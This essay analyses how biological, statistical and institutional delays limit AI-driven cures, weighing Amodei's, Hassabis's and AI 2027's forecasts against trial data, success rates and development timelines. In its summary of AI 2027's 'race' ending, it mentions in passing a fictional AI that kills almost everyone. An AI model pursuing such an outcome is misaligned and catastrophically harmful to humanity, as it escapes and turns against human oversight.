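# Biological and clinical timescales as limits on rapid medical transformation

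## What AI scenarios claim about medicine, and how a treatment reaches patients

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a treatment that doctors can give to patients. It begins with laboratory experiments, continues through animal studies and several rounds of human trials, and ends with regulatory approval, manufacturing and prescribing. Bringing a new medicine to market typically takes over a decade, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI*.

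Since 2024, some of the best-known people in artificial intelligence (AI) have predicted far faster progress. In their scenarios, AI soon outperforms human scientists, and most diseases have cures within a few years. A few scenarios also include an end to ageing. Greater intelligence would help with much of the work, but some of the work is waiting for cells to grow, for a disease to run its course, for enough patients to fall ill or stay well, or for a permit. How far medicine can change in five or ten years depends on how much of that time is spent waiting and which waits can be avoided.

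### The predictions and their starting points

The most detailed prediction is that of Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience. He starts his clock at the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and able to direct laboratory work through people and robots. From then on, he guesses, the major discoveries could come at least ten times faster, "giving us the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". (He thinks a small number of new tools and techniques drive most progress, and that cleverer researchers would find them sooner.) His list for that window includes:

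- **Infections:** "Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease". Whether the diseases vanish everywhere depends, he adds, on poverty and inequality.
- **Cancer:** "Elimination of most cancer". Falls of 95% or more in both new cases and deaths "seem possible", though some rare cancers may persist.
- **Alzheimer's disease:** prevention, possibly by fairly simple means once researchers understand the cause. Damage already done may be very hard to reverse.
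- **Lifespan:** "Doubling of the human lifespan", to about 150 years.

He also expects cures for most genetic disease and most mental illness. He says he used no rigorous method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong.

Demis Hassabis has made a broader claim with less detail. He heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 an interviewer on the television programme *60 Minutes* asked him whether AI could end all disease. He replied, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so", according to Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025). He did not make the timing conditional on powerful AI, so his date would be about 2035.

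CBS News also quotes Hassabis as saying in the same interview that it takes ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI might cut this "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". But ten years and billions of dollars is roughly what it takes to bring a medicine to market, including trials, while months or weeks makes sense only for the first step, designing the molecule.

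*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) has the fastest timeline. It is a month-by-month story of AI overtaking humanity, with two endings. Even in the ending that goes badly, its infographic has cancer and ageing cured by 2029, along with "mind uploading" (copying a brain into software). In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the scenario partly because he thought people with such medicine could defend themselves far better than the story allows.

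The text of the *AI 2027* endings is more modest than the graphic he describes. In the "race" ending, AI becomes far better than the best humans at every cognitive task in December 2027. By mid-2028 new medicines appear every week and move through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". There are "cures for most diseases" by late 2029, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, where humans keep control, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and "cures for many diseases" follow the next year. Neither ending mentions a cure for ageing.

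In the race ending, cures for most diseases arrive about two years after superintelligence. It might be fairer to compare this with Amodei's forecast by counting from June 2027, when the fictional company has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow from Amodei. That gives two and a half years, half of Amodei's shortest figure. Amodei also doubts that anyone could get a hundred years of progress in one year, and he places mind uploading outside his timeframe.

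The dates in *AI 2027* have shifted since publication. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. In 2026, AI Futures, a blog by the same authors, reported a shift back towards earlier dates. These changes don't affect the medical claim, which is about the time between very capable AI and the cures.

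Hassabis may have retreated a little from his earlier forecast. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* that in February 2026 he spoke of "a kind of new golden era of discovery" in "10, 15 years' time", with AI curing major diseases. That is a later date and a smaller promise than he gave the year before. Yet in June the interviewer Roberto Nickson, introducing *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (2026), still summed up Hassabis's view as curing every disease on Earth within a decade. The wording is Nickson's, so it is weak evidence either way. In February Hassabis also hoped that his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, would begin clinical trials by the end of the year. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and good preclinical results, but its first programmes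 were still on their way "towards clinical trials".

Amodei has not scaled back his forecast. According to two news reports, *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (The News International, 2026) in August and *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) in September, he expects AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. This period seems to start from the present, whereas the one in his essay started from the arrival of powerful AI. Either Amodei now thinks powerful AI has more or less arrived, or the journalists left out that condition. The dates match in any case, because the essay pictured its list complete "7-12 years from now" if AI came early, which means 2031 to 2036, the same span as five to ten years from 2026.

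Drug companies tend to describe slower change. In December 2026, Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review article that compared Amodei's promise with the view of Chris Boshoff of Pfizer, who sees AI spreading quietly through drug development without suddenly overturning it.

### What "cured" can mean

These predictions are hard to test partly because "cured" can mean at least four things. The weakest claim is that someone has discovered a molecule or procedure that would cure the disease, although nobody can yet be sure that it does. A stronger claim is that trials in people have established that the treatment works and what harm it does. A third is that a regulator lets companies sell it. The strongest is that most people with the disease receive it. Each stage can come years after the one before, so a scenario can be right about a discovery and still be badly wrong about when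 patients receive the treatment.

*A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws part of this distinction for ageing. It separates the question of whether a superintelligent AI could stop ageing after a few years from the question of whether hardly anyone would then die of age-related disease. Although the post is hostile to AI companies' promises, it concedes on the first question that such an AI might learn much from vast numbers of miniature laboratory experiments and from short-lived worms, even without long human trials. This concession does not settle whether deaths from age-related disease would become rare.

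Amodei's cancer prediction is the strongest kind of claim, because deaths from cancer cannot fall by 95% unless nearly everyone who needs the new treatments gets them early enough. He assumes that medicines, once developed, "generally are successfully deployed and used". His prediction for Alzheimer's is looser, since he says only that there is a good chance of preventing it "eventually". His lifespan prediction would have to be a forecast from something measurable sooner, because nobody could be observed reaching 150 within ten years. Someone aged 90 at the start would be only 100 at the end. Amodei more or less accepts this when he guesses that the most important need is a reliable biological marker of ageing.

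In *AI 2027*, "There are cures for most diseases" could mean that approved medicines exist for most diseases or that there is little illness left. The slowdown ending leans towards the second reading, because it lists cures among the things that, like robots, "become commonplace" in 2029. Hassabis's phrase "cure all diseases" sounds like the strongest meaning, but his supporting example was about designing molecules, which is part of discovery.

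### From a target to a patient

An imaginary drug for osteoporosis, the thinning of bone that leads to fractures in old age, illustrates the stages. Researchers first need a **target**, meaning a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity they want to change. Here it might be a protein that slows bone-building cells. Chemists, increasingly with AI, then design compounds to block the protein. Biologists test the compounds on cells in a dish, and perhaps on organoids, which are small three-dimensional tissues, grown from stem cells, that copy some features of an organ.

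Researchers test the best compounds in animals. In some studies they check whether the drug thickens bone. In others they look for poisoning, often at doses well above what a patient would take, and measure how long the drug stays in the body. All the work up to this point, in cells, tissues and animals, is called **preclinical research**.

Before anyone takes the first dose, the developer needs permission from a regulator and from an ethics committee. Human trials then usually come in three phases:

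- **Phase I** mainly tests safety and dose, typically in some tens of people, who are often healthy volunteers.
- **Phase II** looks for first signs of benefit, typically in up to a few hundred patients. For the bone drug, doctors would probably measure bone density. This is a **surrogate endpoint**, a marker that stands in for what patients care about because it changes sooner.
- **Phase III** tests for benefit in large groups, often thousands of people. Chance decides who gets the drug and who joins the control group, which gets a dummy pill or the existing treatment. Here the researchers would count fractures. A fracture is a **clinical endpoint**, an outcome that patients feel or live by, like a stroke or death.

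Many candidates fail along the way, and the share that fails between one stage and the next is called **attrition**. When a candidate fails late, its developers lose time as well as money, because they have to go back to another compound, or to another target if the biology was wrong, and take the new candidate through the same stages.

If Phase III succeeds, the regulator's staff review the data and inspect the factory. For serious diseases, the FDA can grant **accelerated approval**, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, on condition that later trials confirm the benefit. Manufacturing is also difficult because every batch must match the product tested in the trials, and some cell therapies need a separate batch for each patient. Doctors then have to find the patients, and many people with osteoporosis learn they have it only after breaking a bone. Someone also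 has to pay for the drug, and patients have to keep taking it.

Some testing continues after that. If the bone drug causes a dangerous reaction in one person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will most likely include no case, and doctors will learn of the danger only after many more people have taken the drug.

Among AI companies, Insilico had drug candidates in trials in China in January 2026, while Isomorphic Labs had not yet brought a drug to trials, Lichtenberg reports. Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at Novartis, suggests in the same article that AI could eventually take years off discovery but that no algorithm can bypass human safety trials. Developers can do some of the later work in parallel. For example, a company can build its factory while Phase III is still running, if it accepts the risk of owning a factory for a drug that fails. Other steps have to be done in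 series, such as choosing the dose for Phase III, which depends on the results of Phase II.

### Three kinds of delay

All this takes time for three reasons, all of which Amodei mentions in his essay, though he does not sort them this way.

**Biological delay** is the time that processes in living things take. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal studies take months or more, and a slow disease can take decades to pass from its first changes to its symptoms. (Doctors call the course of an untreated disease its **natural history**.) Each experiment therefore has a **latency**, a time it takes no matter how clever its designer is. A million copies of an AI can start a million experiments on the same day, but no experiment will finish sooner. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the latencies add up, so five successive two-year studies take ten years, however many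 research groups take part.

**Statistical delay** comes from the need to tell a real effect from luck. In many Phase III trials the thing that matters is the number of fractures, strokes or deaths that have occurred, and an **event-driven trial** ends only when that number reaches a target set in advance. The target depends on the size of the effect. Statisticians express the effect as a **hazard ratio** (HR), the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. With two equal groups and the usual standards of proof (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a common approximation is:

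events needed ≈ 31 ÷ (ln HR)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. A bone drug that cuts fractures by a quarter has a hazard ratio of 0.75 and needs about 380 fractures. One that halves them needs about 65.

If 2 in every 100 untreated people break a bone each year, reaching 65 events for the drug that halves fractures means following roughly 4,300 people for one year, or 430 people for ten. The weaker drug would require about 22,000 people for a year. More money and volunteers can therefore shorten the statistical delay, but better drugs shorten it most. Amodei relies on this last point when he blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work.

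However, this calculation treats 12,000 people followed for a month as equal to 1,000 people followed for a year, which is valid only if the drug acts at once. If new bone takes a year to become strong enough to prevent fractures, a one-month trial will find no benefit, even with a million participants. Recruiting more people therefore cannot shorten a trial below the time the drug takes to work.

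**Institutional delay** is the time organisations spend on ethics reviews, hospital contracts, finding willing patients, waiting for the regulator and negotiating prices. Amodei thinks a good part of it is unnecessary, and many people who run trials would agree. It is also the kind of delay that laws, budgets and competent software can most directly reduce. It can be hard to separate from other kinds, because slow recruitment may result from bad organisation or, for a rare disease, from a shortage of patients.

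A scenario that removes one kind of delay leaves the others in place, and may save less time than it seems to. If a hospital contract and an animal study each take six months and run side by side, abolishing the contract saves no time. *AI 2027* is open to this objection. The only obstacle to new medicines that its endings name is the FDA, which the slowdown ending staffs with superintelligent "bureaucrats". The phrase "through the FDA" may be meant to include the trials that the agency demands, but better officials would shorten the queue and the paperwork, not the time patients in the trials take to fall ill or recover. *AI 2027* is much more careful about robots, where it states that the bottleneck is physical.

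The delays also differ so much between diseases that a single deadline for "most diseases" is hard to interpret. An antibiotic for pneumonia shows its effect within days or weeks and patients are plentiful, so once the drug exists, a determined government could remove much of the remaining delay. But suppose a pill is meant to be taken by healthy people at fifty to prevent Alzheimer's disease at seventy-five. Even with a perfect drug, instant regulatory approval and unlimited volunteers, its developers would have to wait for the control group to grow old, unless they had an earlier marker they could trust.

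## Arguments about how much intelligence can shorten medical research

Amodei treats intelligence as one factor of production among several, like labour, land and capital. An air force short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he suggests asking similarly how much a given scientific task would gain from a cleverer scientist. He calls this gain the "marginal returns to intelligence". Where it is low, something else must be in short supply. In biology, the limiting factors he names are good data, the speed of the physical world, the complexity of the body and, once trials begin, human rules and institutions. He therefore rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

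### The case for a tenfold gain

Many biologists think AI can analyse data better but can't produce more of it. Amodei answers that he is describing a "virtual biologist" that would do all of a biologist's work, including inventing new methods. He expects most of the gain to come from a small class of discoveries that provide new tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely. He estimates that biologists make about one such major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in the field.

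Amodei argues that cleverer researchers would make such discoveries sooner. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many began as small projects nobody thought promising. He also thinks many could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists had known of the system since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to see how they could use it.

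The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s, but they did not show that the sequences belonged to an immune system until 2007, after laboratories had read the DNA of many bacteria and viruses. The gene-editing tool followed five years later. A cleverer biologist might have saved some of those 25 years, but part of that time was spent collecting the data that made the idea possible.

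It is also unclear how quickly better tools lead to better medicine. The biotech investor Elliot Hershberg notes in *AI Versus Eroom's Law* (The Century of Biology, 2026) that the cost of reading DNA has fallen exponentially, yet regulators still approve only about 50 new drugs a year.

Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold gain, rather than a hundredfold one, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce by logic. He thinks a hundred years of progress in one year would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new equipment. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average. These views are consistent if the delay is a fixed wait at the start, which would use up most of a one-year period but much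 less of a ten-year one. After that wait, the results of many parallel projects could arrive together. He thinks that many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another.

His essay suggests that human trials taking about a year from start to finish, with "a few tries" for each problem, would be fast enough for his forecast. As evidence, he cites the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months and, he thinks, should have approved in about two. Those vaccines were close to a best case for fast trials, because infections were common during the pandemic and people fell ill within days of catching the virus.

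The one-year figure came up again in February 2026, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In the published transcript, Patel says "suppose it takes a year", although critics have since quoted the figure as Amodei's prediction. Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast".

### Adding up the time

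A simple formula shows how much depends on the waiting. Suppose a research programme has *n* cycles, each of which needs the result of the one before. In every cycle, researchers spend some time *t* thinking (reading, designing the experiment, working out what the last result meant) and then wait for a time *L*, the latency of the experiment. The total time is

T = (t₁ + L₁) + (t₂ + L₂) + … + (tₙ + Lₙ)

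A research programme of six cycles, each with 8 months of thinking and 4 months of experiment, would last 72 months. If AI cut the thinking time to almost nothing, the experiments would still take 24 months, so faster thinking alone could make the programme at most three times faster. With an AI that thinks only ten times faster than people, the programme would take about 29 months, and making the AI infinitely fast would save only about five more.

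Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. When all the cycles are alike, the largest possible gain from faster thinking is 1 + t/L. A tenfold gain is therefore possible only if thinking currently takes at least nine months for every month of experiment. Amodei's description of ideas going unused for decades implies a ratio at least that high, which may be right for some tools. For slow diseases, the experiments are more likely to take longer than the thinking. If each experiment takes two years instead of four months, the six cycles last 16 years, and instant thinking would shorten them only to 12.

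Greater intelligence could do more than speed up the thinking, though. The table applies several changes to the original 72-month programme.

| Change | Total time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking ten times faster | 29 months | 2.5 times |
| Thinking time near zero | 24 months | 3 times |
| Thinking time near zero, three cycles instead of six | 12 months | 6 times |
| Thinking time near zero, experiments of one month instead of four | 6 months | 12 times |
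| Thinking time near zero, all six experiments at once | 4 months | 18 times |

The dispute is therefore mostly about the last three rows. Amodei expects AI to choose experiments better, which would reduce the number of cycles, and to develop faster kinds of experiment. The bottom row applies only if no experiment depends on the result of another.

Parallel work can also shorten a serial programme, by letting researchers test many ideas in each cycle. Suppose each idea has a one-in-six chance of working. Researchers who test one at a time will need six cycles on average. If they test ten at a time, at least one will work in 84% of cycles, and the average falls to 1.2 cycles, or less than five months. But this assumes that the ideas fail for unrelated reasons. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will fail together, and the researchers will learn little more than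 they would have from one experiment.

The same arithmetic affects what "100 years of progress" could mean. If each programme takes 24 months, ten years has room for five that build on one another, which would once have taken 30 years. Any number of other programmes could run alongside them, so the decade might produce as many separate discoveries as a normal century but advance any one chain of dependent programmes only as far as a normal 30 years would. Whether that counts as a century of progress depends on how much of medicine consists of long chains, which nobody has measured.

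The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because researchers often plan or even start the next experiment before the last one has finished. But it is too optimistic in others, because it assumes unlimited laboratories, animals, patients and money, and excludes the time needed to manufacture and deliver a treatment. It also leaves out queues, which will increase latency if AI produces drug candidates faster than hospitals can test them. Amodei made a similar prediction to Patel, that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up", and he argues for regulatory reform partly for that reason.

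### Better drugs and faster trials

The best-known reply to Amodei is *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) by Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist and co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, whose goal is more and cheaper trials. She is among those who attribute the one-year figure to Amodei, but her argument doesn't depend on who said it. She thinks he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. AI may well improve the chance of success, but however good the drug is, it takes time to find 1,000 patients at ten hospitals and wait for their bodies to respond.

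This argument is largely right for any single trial, although a drug with a large effect needs a smaller or shorter one. It is less convincing for the total time needed to find a treatment that works, because a higher success rate means fewer attempts. Teslo estimates that about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, or one in ten attempts. Hershberg reports that drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence supports the way they work. A success rate of 20 to 30% would reduce the ten attempts to between three and five. Where companies make those attempts one after another, this could save a very large number of years, even if each trial took as long as it does now. However, finding a treatment would still take at least one attempt, and a higher success rate would not shorten that attempt's trial.

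Teslo also questions where high success rates would come from. Small early trials test a drug and teach researchers how the drug and the disease behave in people. Most AI systems for drug development have learned mainly from cells in dishes and from animals, and she doubts that they can predict results in humans with near certainty without much more human data. Better models would then need more trials, and the loop would be "only as fast as its slowest component, the trial itself". In the formula, each improvement to the AI would add a cycle whose latency is the length of a human trial.

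How serious this is depends on what the models need to learn. Small studies of how a drug moves through the body can be quick, and many can run at once. Teslo wants far more of them. But if the models need to learn what prevents dementia, the data will arrive only as fast as dementia develops. Teslo also expects investors to favour diseases with quick results, such as cancer, over slow ones such as ageing. She cites osteoporosis as a warning, because it has an unusually reliable rat model but the cost of fracture trials has driven investors away.

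### Delays that intelligence may not reach

In an episode of their podcast *Hard Drugs*, Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen (2025) asked what AI could speed up at each step from discovery to patient. Their answers were roughly as follows.

| Bottleneck | What AI might do | What would still take time or money |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a disease | Find patterns in large sets of data | Collecting data on rare and neglected diseases |
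| Finding a drug | Design molecules, find new uses for old drugs | Testing them, since most will fail |
| Laboratory models | Build simulated cells | Experiments to check the simulations |
| Proof of benefit | Improve trial design and recruitment | Slow outcomes, rare diseases, outbreaks that end too soon |
| Biological markers | Suggest better ones | Showing that changing the marker changes the disease |
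| Safety | Predict liver metabolism and drug interactions | Large samples to detect rare harms |
| Manufacturing and delivery | Find useful combinations of cheap existing drugs | Factories, skilled staff, working health systems |
| Incentives | Advise people which neglected problems to work on | Paying for antibiotics and for diseases of poor countries |
| Public trust | Give people better information | Persuading them to believe it |
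| Ambition | Little directly | Money and political will |

Trefethen thinks proving safety is probably harder to speed up than proving benefit, especially for preventive drugs. A dying patient may accept an uncertain risk that a healthy person has much less reason to take. This complicates scenarios that rely on preventing Alzheimer's disease or slowing ageing, because healthy people would have to take the drugs for years.

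Both presenters said AI would not cure all disease within a decade. Trefethen, the more hopeful of the two, considers himself more optimistic than the average scientist and thinks AI systems that reason with one another as scientists could bring progress that is very hard to predict. But he expects the obstacles in manufacturing, delivery and incentives to remain even then, because they were not caused by a shortage of intelligence. Egypt, for example, cut the share of its people with hepatitis C from over 10% to near zero in a few years through screening and treatment, and other countries could do the same now.

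### Whether AI could find ways round the waiting

Amodei's defenders say that critics like Teslo describe today's methods, while Amodei is talking about an AI that would invent new ones. A reader made this case in the comments on Teslo's article at Asimov Press. The reader argued that an AI as good as the best researchers would need no more data than they do, and that it might create much faster ways to get it, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. If the AI could cure a disease in a test system 100 times faster than in a trial, with 99% certainty that the result would carry over to people, the reader thought the trials might take only a couple of years.

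The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the test system is 99% reliable. Human researchers, with the data they have, choose drugs that fail about nine times in ten, so needing only as much data as they do gives little reason to expect 99% reliability. Confirming that figure by the usual statistical standard would also take about 300 predictions checked against results in people, without a single miss. Past trials could supply many of these checks, provided the AI had not already learned their results, but they could not show that the system also works for a kind of treatment nobody has tried.

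In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei is more specific about which steps AI might replace, including some animal toxicity tests, some of the work of choosing a dose, and part of a trial's control group. He also hopes that AI will find early markers for ageing and brain diseases. He writes that these methods "may soon" be ready and asks regulators to decide now what evidence they would accept.

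Some of this is plausible where a new drug closely resembles an old one. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi give the example of biosimilars, near copies of existing biological medicines, in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). Laboratory measurements can compare a copy with the original so closely that a further trial of its benefits may add little. But for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tested in people, they argue, no algorithm's prediction, however confident, can replace a trial. Most of the cures in AI scenarios would be for diseases that medicine cannot yet cure, so they look more like the Alzheimer's drug than the biosimilar.

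AI could help to establish new markers that make trials faster, but the data for doing so would have to come from trials run at their present speed, according to an August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI. Building more laboratories would not produce some of the data any faster. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

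In another exchange under Teslo's article, a commenter claimed that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would have been no better at discovering drugs than a mediocre pharmaceutical scientist today. Amodei's defender replied that von Neumann helped to invent the digital computer, which has contributed to many drugs. This is a good argument that intelligence can change the methods of a whole field, but computers took decades to become important in drug discovery, so the example gives little support to the idea that such a change could happen within ten years.

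Amodei expects the physical world to limit AI at first, and intelligence to find more and more ways around those limits later. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order. The order matters a great deal in scenarios with short deadlines. Suppose AI invents a laboratory test that can replace most long trials, but showing that the test can be trusted takes four years of ordinary trials. That would leave six years to use the test in a ten-year scenario and one year in a five-year scenario.

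## Records of past drug development: durations and failure rates

Drugs that reach the market have typically spent eight to ten years in human trials and regulatory review. About nine in ten candidates that enter trials never reach the market. Both figures come mostly from commercial databases that track thousands of drugs, and they depend a good deal on how researchers count.

### How many drugs fail

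*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced about 15,000 drugs that companies tested between 2000 and 2015, and found that 13.8% of development programmes went from Phase I to approval. *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*, from the American biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, puts the figure at 7.9%. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers and sells data about them, has its own yearly measure, which was 10.8% in 2023, the highest since 2018, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023*.

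Missing records probably explain much of the gap between the first two figures. In the traditional method, researchers estimate the share of drugs that pass each phase and multiply the shares together. If a database holds a drug's Phase I and Phase III trials but not its Phase II trial, the drug can look as if it stopped after Phase I. Wong and colleagues instead followed each drug's whole path and assumed that any drug in Phase III had already passed Phase II. On the same data, the traditional method gave 6.9%, half their estimate. Their assumption can be wrong, because companies sometimes skip Phase II, as Biogen did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but it still seems better than treating a missing record as a failure.

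The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. In these studies a programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug that a company tries against ten cancers and sells for one of them counts as one success and nine failures. When Wong and colleagues looked only at each drug's main disease, the success rate rose to 21.6%. For scenarios about curing most diseases, the lower rate, which counts each disease separately, is more relevant because the drug in this example treats only one of the ten cancers.

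"Success" in an early phase means only that the company moved the drug to the next phase. A company may drop a safe drug because it has run out of money, or advance a weak one because it has no other candidates.

Success rates and times both vary between diseases. The success rates in the table come from Wong and colleagues, and the times come from *Accelerating Drug Development*, an IQVIA white paper by Smith, Hart and colleagues on drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024. The two sources define their disease groups slightly differently.

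| Disease area | Programmes that reach approval | Median time from Phase I to approval | Range for the middle half of drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease (without vaccines in the first column or COVID-19 in the others) | 25.2% | 7.6 years | 4.8 to 10.7 years |
| Autoimmune disease and inflammation | 15.1% | 9.2 years | 6.8 to 10.2 years |
| Cancer | 3.4% | 8.1 years | 5.7 to 11.8 years |

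Vaccines had the highest success rate, at 33.4%, while the rate for drugs for the brain and nervous system was 15.0%. The low rate for cancer drugs casts some doubt on Amodei's forecast for cancer, which is among his boldest. That rate may have risen since 2015, when the data end and drugs that help the immune system attack tumours were only beginning to arrive.

### Where the years go

The times in the table cover only drugs that succeeded. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) also covers only successful drugs, and reports a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval among 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. Neither set of times includes the earlier laboratory and animal work.

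Recent figures show no general speed-up. IQVIA's measure of total development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). However, *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) had given 9.3 years for 2024, so small changes in this series mean little.

Each trial begins with set-up, when the company writes the plan, passes ethics review and signs contracts with hospitals. Recruitment, treatment, any further follow-up and analysis come next. After the last trial, the regulator reviews the results. Wong and colleagues put the median length of a single trial at 1.6 years in Phase I, 2.9 in Phase II and 3.8 in Phase III.

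Recruitment is often the longest part of a trial. Applied Clinical Trials reports that it took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Part of the increase came from a change in the mix of trials. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) shows that cancer trials recruited faster than before but made up a larger share of the total.

Two current Phase III trials, both listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic* (2026), are expected to take longer to recruit patients than to produce results after recruitment ends. Rentosertib is an AI-discovered pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The first patient in its trial received a dose in September 2026. About 320 patients will each take the pill or a placebo for one year, and the trial registry gives October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.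 The last patient must therefore start by about October 2028, which leaves roughly two years for recruitment and one year for that patient's treatment. Generate Biomedicines began testing an asthma antibody in January 2026. It expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028 and to have results six to twelve months later.

This supports Amodei's view that organisations cause much of the delay. If every patient in the rentosertib trial could start on the first day, the trial would take a little over a year instead of three. But that would require 320 willing patients with a fairly rare disease to be ready at once, and each would still need a year of treatment.

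Time also passes between trials, while companies study results, raise money and decide whether to continue. Roland reports that these gaps totalled 17 months per programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. They grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute.

Regulatory review takes a smaller share of development time. The FDA aims to finish in about ten months, or six for priority drugs, and Brown and colleagues found one review that took only 75 days. The superintelligent officials in *AI 2027* could therefore save less than a year on most drugs. Drugs that failed their first review took 1.8 years longer to develop than others, so the officials might save more time on those.

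### What AI has shortened so far

Formation Bio, a company that buys promising drugs and runs their trials, claims that AI can shorten a trial by up to half. According to *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026), the savings come from recruitment, regulatory filings and analysis, and the company does not use AI to shorten the treatment period.

The evidence is better for a much smaller task, checking whether patients qualify for a trial. In 2024, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested TrialGPT, a program that compares patients' records with a trial's entry rules. Clinicians who used it spent about 40% less time on screening. This saves staff time, but a trial will fill sooner only if screening was holding it up. Often the problem is that too few suitable patients live near a participating hospital, or that they don't want to join.

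Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports no effect of AI on the industry's overall speed. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, quote the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who fears that AI will mostly help with statistics and regulatory writing, and much less with opening hospital sites and enrolling patients.

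Reorganisation seems to have achieved more. Smith and colleagues report that the drug company Eli Lilly cut its average development time from about 10.5 years to between 8 and 8.5. It sped up decisions, improved recruitment and used software to model possible trial results in advance. IQVIA sells help of this kind, so it has a reason to present the case favourably, but a two-year reduction is plausible because the gaps between trials alone last well over a year.

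### What a perfect success rate would save

Raising the success rate from 10% to 100% would cut the average number of candidates per approved drug from ten to one, but it would not shorten the approved drug's trials.

How much time better prediction saves depends on whether companies test candidates one after another or at the same time. Suppose 60% of candidates pass Phase I, 30% of those pass Phase II, and 55% of those pass Phase III and review, for an overall success rate of about 10%. If the phases last 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years, with no gaps between them, a success takes 8.3 years. A failure takes about 3.5 years on average, because most failures come early. A company that starts each candidate only after the last one has failed would wait about 40 years on average for its first success, compared with 8.3 years if it could predict perfectly which candidates would succeed.

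But if 30 candidates start together and fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, also in 8.3 years. Perfect prediction would then save a lot of money but almost no time. Most diseases lie between these extremes. Alzheimer's research has been closer to the first, because many of its candidates targeted the same protein and their failures were not independent.

A company that knew its drug worked would also finish the one remaining attempt a little sooner, because it would not need to stop between phases to decide whether to continue.

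### The fastest ordinary drugs

Among the cancer drugs that Smith and colleagues studied, the fastest tenth took less than about five years from Phase I to approval. The fastest drug in Brown and colleagues' data was osimertinib, a lung cancer drug that took 984 days, or 2.7 years. In *AI 2027*, cures arrive about two years after superintelligence. If those cures are approved medicines that begin human trials after superintelligence, most diseases would need a drug that is faster than osimertinib was.

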